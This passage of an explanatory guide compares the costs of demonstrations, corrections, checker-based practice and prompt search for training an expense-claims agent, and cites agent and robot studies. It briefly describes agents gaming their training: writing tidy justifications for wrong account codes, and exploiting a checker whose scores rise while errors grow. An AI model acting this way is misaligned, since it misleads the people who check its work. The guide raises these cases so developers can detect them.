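All the operator's corrections count as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the researchers used no corrections and collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds. Success passed 90 per cent after the first round, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50 per cent overall. For assembling boxes, they collected 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. If each attempt lasted ten minutes, the time limit in the tests, the 1,920 box-assembly attempts would take 320 robot-hours.

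On varied laundry and espresso making, practice more than doubled output and roughly halved failures. It also fixed a specific fault in the original policy, which often folded a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without new demonstrations or corrections, the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Practice saved skilled demonstration, but people still had to label the attempts and reset the scene.

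### Learning from what happens next

Many agents have no checker to practise against. A web form may accept a claim without indicating whether each field is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, get more from demonstrations in such cases by letting the agent try other actions in the states the expert reached and recording what happens. If a clerk entered a valid date, for example, the agent might try an invalid one and see the error message.

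In one version, the model learns to predict the result of each action before it trains on the demonstrations. In the other, it compares the results, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and then learns to produce both the explanation and the action. Neither version uses a reward. The table shows success rates for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Imitation only | Predicting results | Explaining choices |
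|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, online shopping | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| ALFWorld, household tasks in text | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| TravelPlanner, planning trips | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| WebArena-Lite, using websites | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

In WebShop, the new methods beat imitation on the full set of demonstrations while using only an eighth of them. In ALFWorld, they needed half. DPO, with the expert's actions as the preferred ones, gave smaller gains, and its performance then collapsed within tens of updates. On three tasks with checkers, reinforcement learning also reached higher final performance when it started from models trained with the new methods than when it started from models trained by ordinary imitation.

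Trying two alternatives at each step of 280 recorded claims would take 16,800 actions. At the earlier cost per step, that is about 150 dollars, the price of only ten more demonstrations. But the developer would also have to return a test copy of the system to the right state each time, and the gains on realistic websites were small in absolute terms. An agent that fails more than 90 per cent of the time is far too unreliable to file claims.

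### Signs of a bad split

Zhang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on models with no supervised training, and this gave the worst results on every task they tried. If a batch of practice claims contains no successes, the agent probably needs more demonstrations, which should cover the claims it always fails. Ten recordings of shared hotel bills may help more than another hundred of ordinary claims.

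An agent can also learn to copy the style of good work without learning to do it well. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without seeing the results of alternative actions. Training on these reasons cut its success rate in WebShop from 47.3 to 25.0 per cent. A claims agent might write a tidy justification for each wrong account code. Counting well-presented claims separately from correct ones would show whether this was happening.

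Imitation can damage skills the model already had. Before imitation, the model did slightly better in ALFWorld when asked to reason at greater length. After it was trained to imitate demonstrations without such reasoning, the same request cut its success rate from 80.5 to 25.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning may do less damage. In a version of Patel and colleagues' model with several skills, it strengthened the skills the task used and left the others largely intact. A developer can detect losses by testing the agent on the same older tasks after each stage.

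*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) finds that the model with the highest score after imitation is typically not the best one after reinforcement learning, and that scores often keep rising even when training repeats the same demonstrations to excess. It is therefore safer to save several versions during imitation and give each a short trial of reinforcement learning. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) does this for multi-step web tasks. It starts reinforcement learning from different points in the imitation run to see how to divide computation between a large teacher's demonstrations and a smaller student's own attempts.

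If the agent's accuracy levels off near the clerk's 95 per cent and its remaining mistakes match the clerk's, too much of the budget is going to demonstrations. Speed can level off too, and Amin and colleagues used practice partly because operators' corrections do little to make a robot faster. Once accuracy has levelled off, money is better spent on checking finished claims against the receipts than on more recordings.

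## Choosing a method for an agent that non-experts will use

The cheapest method for an agent depends on numbers that its developer usually hasn't measured. A pilot of about 30 claims gives rough estimates of five of these numbers, some much rougher than others.

### What to measure in a pilot

The *starting success rate* determines whether the agent can begin practising or needs demonstrations first. To estimate it, the agent attempts 30 different claims once each, and a clerk marks the results. If all 30 are wrong, the true rate could be nearly 10 per cent, because an agent that succeeds 9.5 per cent of the time would fail all 30 about one time in 20. If three are right, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 per cent. At 2 per cent, 72 per cent of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of groups at 27 per cent. If one in ten still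 succeeded, another 270 attempts would narrow the range to about 7 to 14 per cent, and would cost $73 to run and about $450 for the clerk to mark.

The clerk also records the 30 claims with the agent's controls, which gives the *time per demonstration* and shows whether the company can afford many of them. The average time is the pilot's most reliable figure. If individual times typically differ from the average by half its value, the average of 30 is accurate to within about 18 per cent. The average may still be too high for later work, because people improve with practice. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) cites evidence that people get better at guiding a robot by hand over several sessions.

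To estimate how hard it is to recover from a mistake, the developer puts one mistake into each of 30 half-finished claims and asks the clerk to finish them. The fall in the clerk's success rate shows roughly how recoverable the mistakes are, and the developer uses this to choose between collecting corrections and collecting more demonstrations. If the clerk normally gets 95 per cent right and now gets 27 out of 30, the difference could easily be chance. Even if the clerk recovers from 30 wrong dates, the developer learns nothing about whether a mistake can be fixed after the agent has submitted the claim.

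*Agreement among judges* determines whether the company can rely on their judgements and how many it needs for each claim. If two people agree on 24 of 30 claims, their true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 61 to 92 per cent. Some of that agreement is due to chance. For *LocalLSTC* (2026), two PhD-level AI researchers applied three yes-or-no labels to 185 runs by computer-use agents. They agreed on one label for 89 per cent of the runs, but two people applying it at random at the same rates would have agreed on 68 per cent. They agreed on all three labels for only 63 per cent of the runs.

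Whether practice is safe depends on the checker's error rate. A checker that rejects all 30 wrong claims in a pilot might still pass nearly 10 per cent of wrong claims in general. At that rate, an agent that gets one claim in ten right would earn almost as many rewards for wrong claims as for right ones. If the checker rejects all the wrong claims in a pilot of 150, the upper limit on its error rate falls to about 2 per cent. Producing and marking those 150 claims costs about $290.

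The test claims should include failures that are hard to spot. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) tests checkers on 321 labelled runs, including some with partly finished tasks, missing files, or results that look right on the screen but are wrong in the system's records. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two remedies: looking for specific visual evidence that each task is complete, and having several different models vote.

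Excluding the extra 270 attempts, the pilot costs about $1,100 at the prices used so far. Most of that pays for the clerk's recordings, which the developer can reuse for training.

### Who can act, judge or describe

Next, the company should find out what each available person can do. If someone can do the task through the agent's own controls, the company should buy demonstrations first, then corrections if mistakes are easy to undo. If nobody can do that but people can tell a good claim from a bad one, it can buy comparisons or yes-or-no judgements, provided the agent sometimes comes close to finishing a claim.

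Some people can neither demonstrate a task nor judge the agent's work. For example, a temporary assistant who doesn't know the expenses policy can't judge a claim, but can watch a recording and write down what the agent did. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using such descriptions when demonstrations are impossible or cost much more.

Finally, the company has to ask whether a program can check the outcome, because this determines how much practice it can afford. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) notes that real desktop software rarely provides a reliable signal that a task is complete. An expense system is easier to check than most, since a program can look up the submitted amounts.

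The people who train an agent before release are often different from the users who teach it afterwards. A developer can select trainers, instruct them and check their work. *CUA-Suite* ran a pilot study to improve its instructions, trained its annotators and used separate staff for quality control. Users get no such preparation, but they see cases the trainers never thought of.

*RoboPocket* (2026) used 100 demonstrations to train a robot policy to sort blocks, then had four users give 12 corrections each in their own rooms, by phone and without a robot. The score rose from 0.42 to 0.82 in one room and from 0.52 to 0.81 in another. When all 48 corrections came from a single room, the policy did slightly better there but worse in the other three. The claims agent might also gain more from a few corrections in each department than from many in one.

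The time users spend checking and correcting the agent's work is a cost, even when nobody pays for it separately. If each claim takes three minutes, 500 claims a month take 25 hours, worth $750 at a wage of $30 an hour.

### Trying instructions before training

A company can also leave the model's weights unchanged and give it better instructions, examples in the prompt or a stored memory of past mistakes. This is often worth trying first, since the pilot already provides claims to test it on.

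Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared an automatic search for better instructions with reinforcement learning. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts a few tasks, and the algorithm records its work, its scores and any error messages or comments.
2. A language model reads these records and rewrites the instructions.
3. If the new instructions score better on the same tasks, the algorithm tests them on a larger validation set and keeps them.
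4. The next round starts from one of the versions that holds the best score on at least one validation task. This stops the search from endlessly polishing one early success.

On six tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model, GEPA raised the average score by 9.6 points and used about 3,900 episodes per task. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, raised it by 3.7 points with 24,000 episodes. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38 per cent to GEPA's 32. At 27 cents per attempt at an expense claim, GEPA's 3,900 attempts would cost about $1,060 and GRPO's 24,000 would cost $6,480. Instructions produced with GEPA for the small model also improved a different, stronger model by 9 points, so a company might be able to keep them when it changes models.

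The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing instructions instead of weights, because GEPA had access to explanations of what went wrong, while GRPO received only scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this extra information could explain some of the saving. It also cites a later study in which a simpler prompt search was competitive with reinforcement learning, though GRPO kept an advantage on some tasks.

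In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), using GEPA to revise a DeepSeek model's instructions raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent. Some of the gain came from rules about how to write the answer, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. The result comes from a single search, so another run might do better or worse.

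*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) used GEPA, a prompt-search method, to improve a small model at noughts and crosses. The model's rating rose, but its play became repetitive. Against one opponent, it played 6 different games out of 200, down from 96. The researchers concluded that closing the rest of the skill gap would require changing the weights. A developer can also combine prompt search with reinforcement learning. *P^2O* (2026) uses six attempts per problem for reinforcement learning and up to two for prompt search.

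An example in the prompt can help when the instruction leaves the procedure unclear. *UI-Mate* (2026) turns a recorded demonstration into a list of subtasks, each with a goal, a sign that it is complete and a description of the actions. The agent sees detailed steps only for the current subtask, and follows the live screen if it conflicts with those steps. On 33 long office tasks, one demonstration raised the success rate from 17.2 to 35.4 per cent.

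That result is probably close to the best case, because each demonstration was a successful run of the same task used in the test, and the developers had trained the model to use demonstrations. A recording of last month's claim would match this month's claim less closely. *Work2Skill* (2026) also starts from recordings of people at work, but turns them into written skills that an agent can use without the recordings.

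Longer prompts raise the cost of every claim. An extra 2,000 tokens at each of 30 steps adds 12 cents per claim at the earlier rate of $2 per million tokens. With 500 claims a month, that comes to $1,440 over two years, which is more than the search costs.

### Three budgets for the claims agent

The calculations below compare two options in each of three cases, and assume that both options reach the same accuracy. They rest on these assumed numbers:

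| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations needed | 280 | Cloning bound for a million policies |
| Price of a demonstration | $15 | Invented |
| Practice attempts needed | 20,000 | 2,000 successes (invented) at a rate of 10% |
| Price of an attempt | $0.27 | Late-2026 token prices |
| Audit of 200 passing claims | $330 | Two minutes each at $50 an hour |
| Descriptions needed | 2,520 | Nine per demonstration, as in the navigation experiment |
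| Comparisons needed | 700 | Experiments with simulated robots |
| Employees' time | $30 an hour | Invented; two minutes per description, one per comparison |
| Set-up | $1,000 to $13,000 | Invented |

The cost formula then gives these totals:

| Case and option | Set-up | Labels | Attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clerk, no checker:** demonstrations | $3,000 | $4,200 | $0 | $7,200 |
| **Clerk, no checker:** 50 demonstrations, then build a checker and practise | $13,000 | $1,080 | $5,400 | $19,480 |
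| **Checker, 10% success:** practice | $1,000 | $330 | $5,400 | $6,730 |
| **Checker, 10% success:** demonstrations | $3,000 | $4,200 | $0 | $7,200 |
| **Only end users:** descriptions | $5,000 | $2,520 | $680 | $8,200 |
| **Only end users:** comparisons, then practice | $5,000 | $350 | $5,400 | $10,750 |

If a clerk can give demonstrations and no checker exists yet, demonstrations are much cheaper than building a checker. Building one is better only if each demonstration costs more than about $68, which is 82 minutes of the clerk's time at $50 an hour. A 30-step claim should take far less time than that, but a conference claim with several hundred steps might not.

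When a checker already exists and the agent succeeds one time in ten, practice is slightly cheaper at 27 cents per attempt but more expensive at 30 cents. The success rate matters far more than the price per attempt. If the estimate of 10 per cent comes from three successes in 30, the attempts could cost from about $2,000 to $26,000, so the company should run the extra pilot attempts before deciding. It could also first try a prompt search, which costs $1,060 and is worth buying if it has at least a one-in-five chance of making practice unnecessary, ignoring the cost of longer prompts.

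When only end users are available, descriptions are cheaper than comparisons if the employees' time costs less than about $65 an hour. For a firm of lawyers, comparisons would probably be cheaper, because they take about 12 hours of staff time in total, while descriptions take 84. Comparisons also require an agent that can already complete some claims.

Descriptions are also slow to collect. If the company files 500 claims a month and a fifth of employees reply, getting 2,520 descriptions would take more than two years. Paying a group of employees to describe recorded claims before release would be quicker. The cheapest first step is to turn their comments into written instructions and ask them whether the next few claims are right.

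### What developers of computer-use agents and household robots do

Most published recipes from 2025 and 2026 start with imitation, then add practice or corrections. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), from the technology company ByteDance, describes two ways of getting labels from people, one of which has annotators think aloud while they use their own computers. Experts demonstrate complicated tasks, and novices work out unfamiliar ones by trial and error. ByteDance had first tried adding the reasoning to finished recordings, but found the annotators' original thoughts nearly impossible to reconstruct.

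In the second, the model proposes each action and the annotator accepts it or replaces it with a better one. This could suit a clerk who knows the expenses policy but finds the agent's controls awkward. Reinforcement learning comes last, and the model itself scores tasks that have no checker. On one web benchmark, imitation had already brought the success rate to 83.7 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 88.2 per cent.

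Newer training methods rely more on generated tasks. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes a small Microsoft model trained on demonstrations from stronger agents, using tasks drawn from a pool of 293,806 generated ones. It scored 66.0 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the OSWorld benchmark. UI-Mate, whose weights are public, scored 77.0 per cent, above the human figure of 72.4, but succeeded only 41 per cent of the time on the harder office tasks in its own benchmark.

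*Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports when more demonstrations stop helping a household robot. The robot folded clothes successfully 34 per cent of the time after 30 hours of demonstrations, 84 per cent after 120 hours and 82 per cent after 160 hours. At the earlier estimate of $290 per usable hour, the last 40 hours would have cost $11,600 without raising the success rate.

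The researchers then took another version of the policy, with a success rate of 58 per cent, and ran three rounds of corrections, which raised the rate to 74, 82 and then 93 per cent. They collected more corrections for the parts of the task that the robot did badly, but reserved at least 5 per cent for each part so that the robot wouldn't lose what it had learned. A claims developer could divide corrections between receipts, account codes and attachments in the same way.

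*Pixel-UMI* (2026) follows a similar order on a smaller scale. It starts with demonstrations that people perform with their own hands. For folding boxes and hanging jackets, it then adds two rounds of robot runs in which operators correct the robot.

| Source | Order of training | Labels | Who supplied them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* | Further pretraining, imitation, reinforcement learning | Spoken reasoning, accepted or replaced actions, scores | Experts, novices, programs and the model |
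| *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* | Generated episodes, reinforcement learning on recorded steps, distillation | Episodes from more than 170 mobile apps, plus websites and desktops | Models, with people checking some episodes |
| *UI-Mate* | Imitation, reinforcement learning | Filtered agent runs, human recordings, scores | Agents, people and programs |
| *Mage-VL-Cowork* | Five stages, from further pretraining to reinforcement learning | 293,806 generated tasks | Stronger agents |
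| Xu and colleagues | Demonstrations, three rounds of corrections | 532 hours of remote control, about 1,000 with handheld grippers | Remote operators and more than 100 collectors in homes |
| Amin and colleagues | Demonstrations, then practice | 300 attempts per round for laundry, 960 for boxes | Operators and raters |
| *Pixel-UMI* | Demonstrations, two rounds of corrections | 60 corrected runs per task in each round | Demonstrators and robot operators |

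A company that starts from one of these models needs much less data than its developers did. Physical Intelligence found that 1 to 20 hours of data were enough to adapt its π0 robot model to a variety of tasks, which would cost $290 to $5,800 at $290 an hour. Since October 2026, customers have been able to fine-tune Physical Intelligence's newer models by uploading their own data to its online service.

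It is hard to budget from these recipes because they usually leave out prices and labour hours, though AgentNet is a rare exception. *Mage-VL-Cowork* reports that its method cut the recurring cost of each task by 82.6 per cent, but gives no dollar amount. Xu and colleagues give the hours of data but not the operators' wages.

A reader can sometimes work out the price of labelling from the hours it took. *MAADBench* (2026) does this for a project in which people spent 84.3 hours labelling 184 agent runs, or 27.5 minutes per run. At $20 an hour, each run would cost about $9. A company that records its own labelling hours during the pilot will have better figures than most published recipes provide.

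### What to buy next

Once training starts, the agent's failures are a better guide to spending than the original plan.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next purchase |
|---|---|---|
| No successes in the first 30 attempts | The success rate is below about 10%, and may be far below | More pilot attempts, then about 50 demonstrations if they fail too |
| Every attempt at one type of claim fails | The training data lacks that type | Ten demonstrations of it |
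| The agent predicts recorded actions well but gets lost in use | It has never seen how to recover from its own mistakes | Corrections |
| The same request succeeds one day and fails the next | The instructions leave the procedure open | Written steps or one demonstration in the prompt |
| Accuracy stops at the clerk's level, with the clerk's mistakes | Imitation has reached its limit | A checker, then practice |
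| The checker's scores rise but employees find more errors | The agent is exploiting the checker | An audit and repairs to the checker |
| Two judges often disagree about the same claim | The policy is unclear, or one judge lacks information | An hour of the finance department's time to settle the rule |
| The agent works in one office but not in another | The data has too little variety | A few corrections from each office |
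| Users stop commenting | The agent has improved, or users have given up | A paid review of randomly chosen claims |
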